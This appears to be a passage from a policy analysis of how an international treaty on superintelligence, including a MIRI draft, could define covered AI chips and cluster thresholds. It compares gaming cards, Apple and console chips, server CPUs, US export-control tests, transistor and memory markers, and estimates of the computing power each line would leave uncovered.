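Covering the fastest gaming cards would affect many private owners. Valve, which runs the Steam game store, surveys its users' computers every month, and the RTX 4090 has appeared in about 1% of them. Steam has more than 100 million monthly users, so roughly a million people probably own this one model. Most of them use it only for games. If the ban exempts gaming cards, however, it leaves out a large amount of computing power, and anyone can add to that by buying more cards at a shop.

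The MIRI team wants to spare households but has left open whether gaming cards count as AI chips. In an online discussion of the earlier draft treaty, one critic objected to comparing the H100 with ordinary processors, since owners of gaming cards would run into the prohibition first. A contributor to the draft replied that desktop cards sold for AI work, which often come within a factor of three of data-center chips, would probably count as AI chips. The contributor thought that losing top consumer cards would not be so bad, but that banning laptops would be extremely costly or impossible. The contributor held these views weakly and expected the treaty's technical body to decide.

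The two sides are partly arguing about different duties. Under the MIRI draft, cards can count toward a cluster without their owners having to register each one. A household with one or two RTX 5090s is far below the limit of 38 and would have nothing to report, while a company with 500 in a server room would be far above it. Including gaming cards in the cluster rule would therefore place almost no burden on households, and leaving them out would give companies an easy way around the rule.

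The draft's other rules are harder on owners and manufacturers. If gaming cards count as AI chips, someone selling a used card to a neighbour might have to give 14 days' notice. The draft also restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips, so Nvidia and AMD might need permission to develop their next gaming cards. A distributor's warehouse with 129 boxed RTX 5070s would exceed the limit. The treaty could avoid most of these problems by counting gaming cards toward clusters but exempting small sales, and by letting registered shops hold sealed stock.

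An exemption for small quantities has a precedent in the AI Diffusion Rule, which let a buyer in most countries import advanced chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year without a licence. That equals about 4,000 RTX 5090s, or more than a hundred times the MIRI limit. The Semiconductor Industry Association called even this allowance outdated, because some of its members had nearly quadrupled their products' TPP in two years. BIS never enforced the rule, and Holland & Knight reports that the allowance disappeared when BIS rescinded the rest of it in November 2026. Any allowance in a treaty would have to be far smaller, and officials would need to detect people buying through several accounts.

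### Technical features that could justify an exemption

A manufacturer could instead build gaming cards that are hard to combine. When BIS revised its rules in October 2023, it asked for technical solutions that might justify exempting chips from 3A090. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, explored two such solutions in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024).

The first, offline licensing, would make a chip stop working or slow down unless its owner regularly installed a new digital licence. The regulator could refuse to renew the licence if the chip went missing or the owner broke the rules. The second, a fixed set, would limit which chips a processor could exchange data with at high speed. The manufacturer would choose the set in advance, so a later owner couldn't connect the chips into a larger cluster.

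A fixed set suits gaming cards better than licensing does, because games normally run on a single card and players would notice little difference. Licensing would make millions of people depend on a regulator's approval to use their own computers. But a fixed set would not stop someone from using separate cards to run many copies of a small model. It would also have to distinguish between data that a card needs from its own PC, such as the images in a game, and data that the PC is passing on from another card.

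Past attempts to limit gaming cards have had mixed results. In 2021 Nvidia began selling cards that detected when their owners were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved their speed. A few weeks after launching the RTX 3060, it accidentally disabled that card's limit by releasing the wrong driver, and by 2022 miners had found ways around the limit on the other models. The slower AI arithmetic in the RTX 5090 D shows that a manufacturer can reduce one kind of performance without harming games. However, a permanently slower card is simpler to build than one that has to detect forbidden uses.

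These features would not help with cards that people already own, so a treaty could exempt new cards only if they have the features, and count older cards whenever someone gathers enough of them in one place. The features would also have to be more secure than the mining limit, because a government trying to cheat would have far more money and expertise than the miners did.

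## Are Apple chips, consoles and other integrated processors covered?

American export controls exclude the chips in phones, laptops and game consoles under the same exclusion as most gaming cards, if their TPP is below 4,800. But TPP is harder to work out for an integrated chip, because the chip combines CPU cores, a GPU and often a neural processor, which handles tasks such as recognising speech. These parts share memory, so they don't have to copy data to each other.

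### Adding up the processors on one chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds up the TPPs of all the processing units on a chip, so a GPU and a neural processor both count, even though few programs fully use both at once and the two have to share the same memory.

AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, a chip for laptops and small desktops, has a TPP of about 1,350 when its GPU and neural processor are counted together. The GPU performs about 59.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 950, and the neural processor performs 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which adds 400. The CPU cores would add about 130 more. Multiplying AMD's advertised 126 trillion operations per second for the whole chip by 8 bits gives 1,008, which is too low because the GPU scores higher on 16-bit numbers.

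It is unclear whether CPU cores count. BIS's examples of processors covered by 3A090 include GPUs, TPUs and neural processors but not CPUs, and the list is not exhaustive. CPU cores make little difference for most consumer chips, so the table includes them only for the Intel chip, which has nothing else.

| Chip and product | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Basis for TPP |
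|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A18 Pro (iPhone, 2024) | About 350 | 0.02 | 8 | 60 | Apple for the neural processor, estimate for the GPU |
| Sony PlayStation 5 (2020) | 329 | 0.02 | 16 | 448 | Sony |
| Sony PlayStation 5 Pro (2024) | About 2,400 | 0.15 | 16 | 576 | Sony |
| Apple M3 Ultra (Mac Studio, 2025) | 1,200–1,500 | 0.08–0.09 | Up to 512 | 819 | Mostly estimates |
| Apple M5 Max (MacBook Pro, 2026) | About 1,340 | 0.08 | Up to 128 | 614 | Estimate from Apple's claims |
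| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 (2025) | 1,350 | 0.09 | Up to 128 | 256 | AMD |
| Nvidia GB10 (DGX Spark, 2025) | 2,000 | 0.13 | 128 | 273 | Nvidia |
| Nvidia Jetson Thor (robots, 2025) | 4,140 | 0.26 | 128 | 273 | Nvidia |
| Intel Xeon 6980P (servers, 2024) | 4,194–6,711 | 0.26–0.42 | Up to 3,000 | 614–844 | Calculated from Intel's specifications |

The figures for Apple's chips are the least certain because Apple published GPU speeds for the M1 and M2 but not for recent chips. Outside testers estimate the speed by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the clock speed, which gives the M3 Ultra's GPU about 28 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or a TPP of about 900. Apple rated the M3's neural processor at 18 trillion operations per second, and the Ultra has two of them. Apple did not give the bit length, so together they add 288 to the TPP if the operations are 8-bit and 576 if they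 are 16-bit. Apple claims the M5 Max's GPU has more than four times the peak AI speed of the previous one. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the GPU's TPP is about 1,040.

Independent measurements can also differ from a maker's figure. Nvidia advertises 1,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the GB10, the chip in its DGX Spark desktop computer. Halving this to remove the gain from sparsity and multiplying by 4 for the bit length gives a TPP of 2,000. In October 2025 the programmer John Carmack reported that his DGX Spark delivered about half the quoted performance and drew well under its rated power. BIS would still use Nvidia's figure. Without the exclusion for chips that makers don't sell for data centers, 3A090 would cover the GB10 unless its dies totalled more than 625 square millimetres.

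### Consoles

The PlayStation 5 performs 10.28 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 329, and it takes 771 of them to exceed the MIRI draft's limit of sixteen H100s. For the PlayStation 5 Pro, Sony added circuits that sharpen the picture with a small neural network, and it puts their speed at about 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second. This raises the console's TPP to about 2,400. Its chip measures well under 405 square millimetres, so its density is above 5.92. If BIS ignored how makers market their chips, it would put the Pro's chip in paragraph .a with the H100.

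At the launch price of $700, the 106 Pro consoles needed to exceed sixteen H100s would cost about $74,000, roughly the same as the equivalent gaming cards. But console makers now lock their machines to run only software they have approved. In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory built a supercomputer from about 1,700 PlayStation 3s, which could then run the Linux operating system. Sony removed that option the same year, and the laboratory had to keep its consoles on the old software. These locks are meant to protect sales, and hobbyists have broken several of them, so a treaty could not rely on them to stop a government. They would still slow down ordinary buyers, who face no such restriction on a PC.

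### Server processors

Intel's Xeon 6980P, a CPU, has the highest figures in the table. Each of its 128 cores has circuits that multiply small grids of numbers, performing up to 2,048 8-bit operations per clock cycle. The chip's TPP is 4,194 at its base speed of 2 billion cycles per second. It rises to 6,711 at 3.2 billion, the highest speed Intel lists for all cores running together, but the chip may not sustain that speed while multiplying grids.

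The exclusion does not apply, because Intel sells the Xeon for data centers. BIS asks for the theoretical peak, so read literally, the rule would place the chip in paragraph .a at the higher speed. Even at the lower speed it would probably fall in paragraph .b, since outside estimates put its silicon at about 2,300 square millimetres, for a performance density of 1.8. Intel could reply that BIS named CPUs in the notes to a lower tier of controls but not here. A treaty would have to specify whether it covers server CPUs, because companies run millions of them for websites, banks and hospitals.

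CPUs without such circuits score much lower. AMD (2026) publishes export ratings for its EPYC server processors, but only in Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), the older measure based on 64-bit arithmetic. The fastest, the 192-core EPYC 9965, has an APP of 5.391, which corresponds to about 18 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or a TPP of about 1,150. One EPYC 9965 has seven times the APP that the United States allowed for a whole computer sent to Tier 3 countries in 2006. The limit for most destinations is now 70, so a computer with twelve of these processors needs no licence on the basis of its APP.

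AMD's document also shows why inspectors should check makers' figures. It lists an APP of 1.0291 for the eight-core EPYC 7262 and 0.5146 for the 64-core EPYC 7742 of the same generation. At least one figure must be wrong, most likely because someone put the numbers in the wrong rows. AMD warns that it does not guarantee the calculations.

### Large memory and slow arithmetic

The M3 Ultra has less than a tenth of an H100's TPP, but Apple sold it with up to 512 GB of memory, more than six times as much as an H100 has. A computer with that chip can therefore run models that do not fit on any single data-center chip in the earlier tables. For example, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 336 GB when stored at 4 bits each, which reduces accuracy somewhat. They fit on five H100s, which cost about $156,000 in 2025, or on one Mac Studio for $9,499.

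The Mac's memory is slower than an H100's. If it had to read all 336 GB for every token, it could write no more than 2.4 tokens per second. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. It reads about 37 billion parameters at a time, or 18.5 GB, so the Mac's ceiling is about 44 tokens per second. Users have measured roughly half of that:

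- In March 2025 the reviewer Dave Lee ran DeepSeek-R1, a model of the same size, on one Mac Studio at 17 to 18 tokens per second. The machine drew less than 200 watts.
- The same month Awni Hannun, who worked on Apple's machine-learning software, reported just over 20 tokens per second with an updated DeepSeek-V3.
- In December 2025 the engineer Jeff Geerling linked four Mac Studios, which together had 1.5 TB of memory and cost almost $40,000. They ran Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, at roughly 30 tokens per second.
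- In January 2026 Alex Cheema, whose company EXO Labs makes software for linking computers, reported 24 tokens per second for Kimi K2.5, also a trillion-parameter model, on two Mac Studios.

These speeds are faster than most people read. Geerling's results also show that linking machines increases memory more than speed. A smaller model, Qwen3 235B, ran at about 20 tokens per second on one of his Macs and about 32 on four.

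These machines are slower at reading long prompts, because that depends on arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 74 billion operations per token, so an M3 Ultra would take at least 34 seconds to read a 13,000-token document, while an H100 could do the arithmetic in about one second. EXO Labs compared a Mac Studio with a DGX Spark on an 8-billion-parameter model. The Spark, which has a higher TPP, read the prompt almost four times as fast, but the Mac, which has three times the memory bandwidth, wrote the answer more than three times as fast.

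A computer can run a large AI model without a GPU. In January 2025 Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, described a $6,000 machine with two EPYC server processors and 768 GB of ordinary memory. It ran DeepSeek-R1 with 8-bit numbers at six to eight tokens per second.

All of these people were running one conversation at a time. Data-center chips are far more productive when they serve many users at once. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that each of its servers, with eight H800s, generated an average of 14,800 tokens per second. That is about 740 times as many as one Mac Studio, for perhaps 26 times the price. A Mac could also serve several users at once, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

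Under the MIRI draft, 171 M3 Ultras could stay below the limit of sixteen H100s, even if inspectors counted the neural processors at the higher rating. They would cost $1.6 million and have 68 times as much memory as the H100s. But at 20 tokens per second each, they would write about 3,400 tokens per second, less than a quarter of the output of one eight-chip server, which the draft would also leave unmonitored. Large shared memory lets a person or a small group run a strong model privately, but running thousands of copies this way is expensive. Slow arithmetic is an even greater handicap for training.

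### A line low enough to include phones

BIS has already drawn a line that covers nearly all of these chips. In October 2022, along with 3A090, it created a lower tier called 3A991.p. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), it covers any otherwise unlisted chip that meets either of these conditions:

- a speed of at least 8 trillion operations per second
- links to other chips, not counting its working memory, with a total speed of at least 150 GB/s

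A companion entry, 4A994.l, covers computers that contain such chips.

Ordinary products had already passed the first limit. Apple rated the neural processor in the 2020 iPhone 12 at 11 trillion operations per second, and the M1 chip in that year's MacBook Air has the same one. The PlayStation 5's GPU alone passes the limit. Unlike TPP, the limit doesn't depend on bit length, so a chip can reach it with a TPP of 64 if it works on 8-bit numbers, or 256 if it works on 32-bit ones.

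BIS could set the line so low because crossing it triggers very few restrictions. As ArentFox Schiff notes, 3A991.p carries only anti-terrorism controls, which mainly restrict exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea, and BIS left it out of the new licence requirement for China. These chips also do not count toward the November 2026 limit on remote access.

In 2023 BIS kept the figure of 8 trillion but redefined "operations", after a commenter pointed out that the industry had no consistent meaning for the term. BIS now counts operations the same way it does for TPP. It also made both entries eligible for the licence exception for consumer communication devices, which lets people in heavily sanctioned countries such as Cuba receive personal phones and computers. The new entries had covered devices that this exception was meant for.

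Even a light control creates work for companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS in January 2023 that the October 2022 rules as a whole affected tens of millions of components and other items, each of which needed marking, analysis or other handling. It said that for some products this cost more than the profit from selling them. Another commenter worried that the separate ban on supplying Chinese supercomputers could block the shipment of a standard laptop if someone used it in a supercomputer. BIS replied that its definition of a supercomputer was clear enough.

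Low limits also tend to stay in force long after they stop separating advanced processors from ordinary ones. The same part of the list, 3A991, still includes microprocessors with a clock frequency above 25 megahertz, which desktop processors passed around 1990. The Power Mac G4 ran at 18 times that speed. The list also includes 32-bit processors that perform 5 billion operations per second. BIS can keep such entries because the serious duties depend on the customer, and exporters need a licence for these processors mainly when the buyer is military.

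A treaty could count every processor above a low speed toward its cluster limit. It would fail if it also required registration of all those processors, because companies sell more than a billion phones a year.

A higher fixed limit will eventually reach consumer products too. In its 2023 comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association predicted that laptops, phones and cars would exceed the fixed limits in 3A090 and in the definition of a supercomputer. It wrote that governments had eventually dropped their controls on consumer encryption and satellite-navigation software because these had become uncontrollable, and had restricted dangerous uses instead. The association wanted looser rules, but chips for robots and cars partly bear out its prediction. Nvidia advertises 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations per second for Jetson Thor, an integrated chip for robots, and sells a closely related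 chip to carmakers, including Chinese ones. If that figure assumes sparsity, as Nvidia's figures for its other recent chips do, Jetson Thor's TPP is 4,140. A successor 16% faster would reach 4,800, and exporters would then have to notify BIS before shipping it to a Chinese robot maker.

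## Could the line be drawn by something other than a chip's speed?

A limit on the speed of a single chip eventually covers phones and robots, and it doesn't account for how many chips someone owns. A treaty could instead base its limit on the size of a group of chips, the computing power a customer receives, how a chip was made, or the chip's name.

### Counting clusters

The MIRI draft counts groups. Its covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips with more than sixteen H100-equivalents, or a combined TPP above 253,440. Chips belong to the same group if they meet any of these conditions:

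- They are in the same place.
- The computers that hold them can exchange more than 25 gigabits per second in total.
- A network connects them so that they can work on a task together.

Scher and colleagues' examples of hardware the rule would cover include Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 linked accelerators; Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend accelerators; three eight-chip H100 servers in one building; 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips; and "every supercomputer". Two H100 servers hold exactly sixteen chips, so they fall just outside the rule.

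The team chose 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centers are slower. Nearly all of them are, although the Swiss provider Init7 has sold 25-gigabit connections to homes since 2021. At 25 gigabits per second, two groups of chips would need about 45 seconds to exchange the 140 GB of adjustments from one training step of a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.16 seconds over an H100's own links. Someone who split a cluster between two buildings to avoid the rule would therefore train large models much more slowly.

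The wording of this test is unclear, however. The draft adds up the bandwidth between all the computers, so 26 homes with one-gigabit connections could meet it. The commentary suggests the team meant the bandwidth between two machines.

The last condition has no minimum speed, so it covers computers that cooperate over the ordinary internet. This closes a gap, because developers keep finding ways to train models over slow connections. The draft restricts research on those methods too. But the condition could also cover harmless projects. In 2020 volunteers lent their home computers to Folding@home, which simulates proteins, and the combined network exceeded a quintillion operations per second. If these were 32-bit operations, the total TPP was about 32 million, or 126 times the limit. The project would be a covered cluster only if the volunteers' gaming cards counted as AI chips.

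Scher and colleagues give these reasons for choosing sixteen:

- Sixteen H100s could reach the training level where monitoring begins in about a week, but would need two years to reach the prohibited one.
- Training on this scale probably poses little risk if the treaty also bans research on better algorithms.
- Very few individuals own that much hardware.
- Smaller groups are harder to find.

The last reason sets a practical minimum. The team thinks intelligence services could probably locate a data center with 10,000 H100s from its size and electricity use. It is unsure about 1,000 and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100. Two H100 servers draw up to about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home chargers for electric cars, so inspectors could not find them by looking for unusual power use. They would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians who build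 data centers, and police in the country concerned. If that country's government is cheating, other governments would need their own intelligence and the right to demand an inspection.

The team accepts that the limit might have to fall, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents, and leaves that decision to the treaty's technical body. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the MIRI leaders who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggest requiring monitoring for more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. If that means H100s, their limit is half of the draft's sixteen. But Nvidia also announced the B200 in 2024 and delivered the first ones late that year. Eight B200s have a combined TPP of 288,000, which is more than that of sixteen H100s. A limit defined by the best chips of a given year needs a list of those chips, or governments will disagree about what it means.

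Halving the limit to eight H100-equivalents would allow one standard H100 server instead of two, or 23 RTX 4090s instead of 47. An unmonitored group would need twice as long for any training run, but inspectors would have many more sites to find.

Newer chips use up the allowance faster, as the table shows. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is the source for most of the TPP figures and for the number of units needed to exceed the limit in the November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

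| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units to exceed the MIRI limit (253,440) | Units to exceed the BIS limit (12 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,840 | 17 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 13 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 5 | 223 |
| GB200 NVL72 (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 1 | 5 |
| GB300 NVL72 (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 1 | 4 |

The B300 reached customers in 2025, about three years after the H100, and its TPP is 3.4 times as high. If Nvidia continued at that rate, a single chip would exceed the MIRI limit before 2030. The draft would restrict the design of faster AI chips. Without such a restriction, a treaty's cluster rule would eventually apply to single chips.

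The draft's "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent are meant to stop anyone from assembling a new cluster unnoticed. If the threshold applies to a whole sale rather than to each chip, a shop that sold three RTX 5090s to one customer might have to report it. Scher and colleagues also rely on whistleblowers to report new clusters.

The cluster rule still requires a definition of an AI chip, because inspectors have to know which chips to add up. The team's own example of "every supercomputer" shows the difficulty. Cheyenne, the climate supercomputer that the US government auctioned in 2024, performed up to 5.34 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second. Its TPP of about 342,000 is above the limit, but it had only CPUs, which the draft does not list as AI chips.

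Counting the performance of every processor toward the limit would avoid having to decide which chips count, but it would also cover some ordinary offices. Microsoft requires Copilot+ laptops to have a neural processor that performs at least 40 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of at least 320 if these are 8-bit operations. An office with 793 of these laptops would exceed the MIRI limit.

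### Counting the computing power a customer receives

The November 2026 rule from BIS sets a limit 47 times as high as the MIRI draft's, but it counts only the computing power that a foreign data center provides to companies from China and other restricted places. The MIRI draft counts all the hardware in a place, whoever uses it. Under the BIS rule, a data center with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese companies and stay below the limit.

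BIS adds up the computing power of data centers that are linked physically or digitally, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing chips between linked buildings. Unlike the MIRI draft, the rule sets no minimum connection speed, so BIS has to judge whether the operator runs the sites as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest. Doing so could be an honest way to comply, or a way to keep each part below the limit.

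A customer can also split its orders among suppliers. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators would have 7,000, and no operator would exceed the 12 million limit. BIS could argue that the customer had linked the sites itself by training one model on all of them, but each operator would see only its own part.

BIS also relies on an older rule with a different test. Holland & Knight explains that BIS now reads its 2023 controls as requiring a licence for chips in any foreign data center that provides more than half of its computing power to one of these companies. A small site with 100 H100s would need a licence if a Chinese company rented 51 of them. Each test covers some cases that the other misses, but a large operator with 1,500 H100s could still rent 750 to such a company without exceeding either limit.

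BIS leaves most of the checking to private companies. A chip supplier must ask each foreign data center how it screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a forbidden use. The rule does not cover data centers in the United States, according to National Law Review.

These checks can reveal who a customer is, but a ban would also have to establish what the customer is computing. The rule addresses this in one case, exempting computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, if the operator files a report. But the same chips could train a language model the next day. The MIRI draft would go further and let inspectors rerun a declared task to see whether the result matched.

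A treaty might also require new laws, because many governments regulate the sale of chips more closely than the rental of computing power. WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously said its rules did not apply to providing computing capacity, since the supplier ships nothing to the customer. The agency had also supported a bill that would have extended its authority to remote access. Companies may now challenge whether it can act without such a law.

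This approach also needs a definition, because BIS counts only hardware that it already controls. Electricity consumption is closer to an independent measure. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 6,000 to 8,000 H100s with their servers and cooling. A utility company can measure electricity use without knowing which chips are inside. But the measure also includes data centers that only host websites, so inspectors would have to visit to find out what the electricity was for. It is also far too coarse for a limit of sixteen H100s, which use about a five-hundredth of 10 megawatts.

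### Looking at how a factory made the chip

A factory can measure some properties of a chip before anyone knows how fast the finished product will be. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a die made by TSMC, although US rules had restricted TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. The die reportedly came through another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which denied any business with Huawei.

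Three months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to presume that advanced logic chips, meaning those made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or better or with non-planar transistors, belonged in paragraph .a of 3A090. Holland & Knight (2024) describes the same test in the definition of an advanced-node chip that BIS had updated in December 2024.

A foundry or packaging company could overcome the presumption by attesting that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. It could estimate this number from the die's area and the process's transistor density, without knowing what the circuits did. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS scheduled these increases in advance, a practice that would have avoided some of the delays of the 1990s.

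The number of transistors is a poor guide to AI performance, however, as the makers' published figures show:

| Chip | TPP | Transistors (billions) | High-bandwidth memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,840 | 80 | Yes |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 80 | Yes |
| Google TPU v4 | 4,400 | 22 | Yes |
| Nvidia V100 | 2,000 | 21 | Yes |
| Nvidia A10 | 2,000 | 28 | No |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 76 | No |
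| Nvidia RTX 5070 | 1,976 | 31 | No |
| Apple M3 Ultra | 1,200–1,500 | 184 | No |

Apple's M3 Ultra has more than eight times as many transistors as Google's TPU v4 but at most about a third of its TPP. Apple uses many of those transistors for CPU cores, graphics, video and on-chip memory, while Google designed its chip mainly for multiplication. A treaty covering every chip with at least 30 billion transistors would include the M3 Ultra and a mid-range gaming card but leave out the TPU. The TPU could exceed the limit if a foundry estimated the count from the die's area and the highest density the process allows, because designers rarely fill a whole die at that density. However, this estimate would also bring in more consumer chips.

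Drawing the line by transistor count has advantages, because software can't change the count and a laboratory can check it by cutting a chip open. It would also treat the H20 the same as the H100, since Nvidia reduced the H20's speed but kept all 80 billion transistors.

BIS avoids most of the errors by trusting established companies. It put about thirty designers, including Apple and Nvidia, on an approved list, and their chips do not have to pass the transistor test. A ban could not rely on such a list, because Nvidia designs most of the chips the ban would need to cover.

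The MIRI draft defines advanced computer chips as those made with a 28-nanometre process or a better one, and treats AI chips as a subset. This wider category includes the chips in the iPhone 5s of 2013 and the original PlayStation 4, as well as many ordinary chips in cars and network equipment.

Scher and colleagues do not ask owners to register these chips. The category matters mainly for trade with countries outside the treaty, where the draft would prohibit any sale the technical body had not authorised and tracked. This would prevent a country from avoiding the treaty by buying ordinary chips in bulk for AI. But if a large country stayed outside, officials would have to track its imports of phones, cars and televisions. They could probably approve whole categories of goods at once, but that would require another list.

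A test based on the manufacturing process is easier to apply in factories than in data centers. The foundry knows which process it used, but the process is not visible from outside the chip, and names such as "5-nanometre" no longer describe the size of any particular part. A laboratory can identify the process with an electron microscope, but doing so destroys the chip. The test also can't separate an accelerator from a phone chip, because TSMC makes both with the same processes. It can exclude old chips from consideration, but a treaty would still need another rule for the rest.

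### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory is a better marker for AI accelerators. It consists of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of short links. The stacks are expensive, so companies use them mainly where a program would otherwise wait for data. All the accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Huawei in the earlier comparison of memory and speed have them, including the H20. Most gaming cards, phones and laptops use cheaper kinds of memory.

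In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* added memory stacks to 3A090. The rule covers a stack if its bandwidth exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Each of the five stacks in an H100 carries 670 GB/s on roughly 120 square millimetres, or about 5.6 GB/s per square millimetre. Each of the RTX 5090's sixteen ordinary memory chips carries 112 GB/s on 168 square millimetres, or about 0.67. The limit falls between the two, in a wider gap than most limits on TPP have, so small measurement errors would not change how inspectors classified either kind.

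Inspectors would also have few companies to watch. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, although Chinese companies are developing their own. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring new chips from the memory and processor dies onward, through packaging, testing and assembly into servers, until someone installs them in a registered cluster. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

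Inspectors could also use memory sales to check the register. A country that received a million memory stacks of the type used in the H100 could have built at most 200,000 H100s with them. If its register showed only 100,000 and it had no spare stacks, its officials would have to account for the difference.

However, some accelerators have no high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's T4, L4 and A10 use other types, and the American company Cerebras makes a processor the size of a dinner plate that stores 44 GB on the silicon itself. The marker also leaves out nearly all gaming cards and Apple's chips, although 48 RTX 4090s match sixteen H100s in TPP and Apple's chips can run very large models. It would cover a few consumer products, though, because AMD sold gaming cards with high-bandwidth memory, including the Radeon VII, until about 2019. A treaty that relied on this marker alone would encourage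 manufacturers to design AI chips with other memory, just as Nvidia designed chips to avoid earlier limits.

An inspector who finds high-bandwidth memory on a processor can tell that it probably counts as an AI chip, but not how many H100s it equals. The treaty could limit the number of memory stacks as well as TPP. Sixteen H100s have 80 stacks and an H20 has six, so a limit of 80 would allow 13 unmonitored H20s, instead of the 107 allowed by the TPP limit alone. But older chips would then count for more than their speed justifies. A V100 has four stacks, so someone could keep only 20 of them unmonitored, even though their combined TPP equals that of about two and a half H100s.

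### Naming the chips

A list of chip models is the easiest rule to apply. An owner can check the name on a card against an annex, and an inspector can read a working chip's model number electronically. The Washington Naval Treaty's list of warships worked because the ships were few, large and well known.

Numerical rules tend to produce lists of named products anyway. Within hours of the October 2023 announcement, Nvidia told investors that the new thresholds affected seven products, including the A100, the H100 and the RTX 4090. BIS named two chips as examples in its January 2026 review policy, and Scher and colleagues illustrate their cluster rule with named systems.

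Lists are weaker when chips are new, secret or modified. Google designs TPUs for its own data centers and does not sell them like ordinary products, so a list would depend on what Google disclosed. A government could order a chip that never had a public name. Chips with similar names can also be confused, as with Hygon's K100 and the much faster K100-AI. Workshops have doubled the memory of RTX 4090s without changing the processor. Dishonest sellers have altered the software on old graphics cards so that computers identify them as newer models, and an owner could use the same method to make a powerful card appear to be a weaker one.

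The Chemical Weapons Convention lists specific chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors monitor, but it also prohibits using any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the attack was illegal even though members did not add Novichok agents to the list until November 2019. A treaty on superintelligence could similarly apply its limits on training to all hardware and use a list only to decide which chips people must register. An unlisted chip could then escape registration, but its owner would still break the treaty by using it for a forbidden run.

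Someone would have to decide which chips to put on a list, and would need a reason for each choice. The reason would usually be a chip's speed or memory, so a committee would be defining the covered chips by performance instead of the treaty doing so in its text. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, so if the treaty depended on a list, either government could keep a new chip from its own industry off it. A numerical rule would cover the chip as soon as it existed, and a government that wanted an exemption would have to ask for one.

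## How much computing power does each line leave out?

Any coverage line a treaty draws will leave out some working processors. Their combined computing power, called the uncovered remainder, is roughly the number of units still working times each unit's TPP, divided by 15,840, the TPP of an H100. One million RTX 4090s, at a TPP of 5,285 each, come to about 334,000 H100-equivalents. A PlayStation 5 has a sixteenth of the 4090's TPP, but Sony had shipped about 90 million by the end of 2025, or about 1.9 million H100-equivalents.

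The unit counts behind the estimates below are uncertain because chip makers rarely publish sales by model and nobody records how many consumer machines people have thrown away. The estimates are for the end of 2025, the latest date with good figures for data-center chips.

### Data-center chips

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing hardware. It estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by dividing the company's reported revenue by estimated prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running, since new chips take months to install. A treaty would also have to count the chips not yet installed, so the 20 million figure is the right one here.

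Almost all of this computing power is in chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Adding up the quarterly sales in Epoch AI's database gives about 5.1 million chips below that limit, with a combined 0.92 million H100-equivalents:

- 2.4 million of Google's TPU v5e
- 1.5 million Nvidia H20s
- 1 million of Amazon's older accelerators, Trainium1 and Inferentia
- 0.3 million older Google TPUs, mostly the TPU v4

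Amazon's older accelerators are the least certain part of this estimate, because outside figures range from 200,000 to 1 million. With the lowest figure, the total would be about 0.77 million H100-equivalents.

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, these figures compare chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, not by TPP. Both measures give the same result for most chips, but the TPU v4 runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so it counts for twice as much under TPP. Using TPP would add about 36,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips. This hardly matters for the chips in the list, because Google, Nvidia and Amazon delivered nearly all of them in the three years before the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that a data-center chip lasts three to six years.

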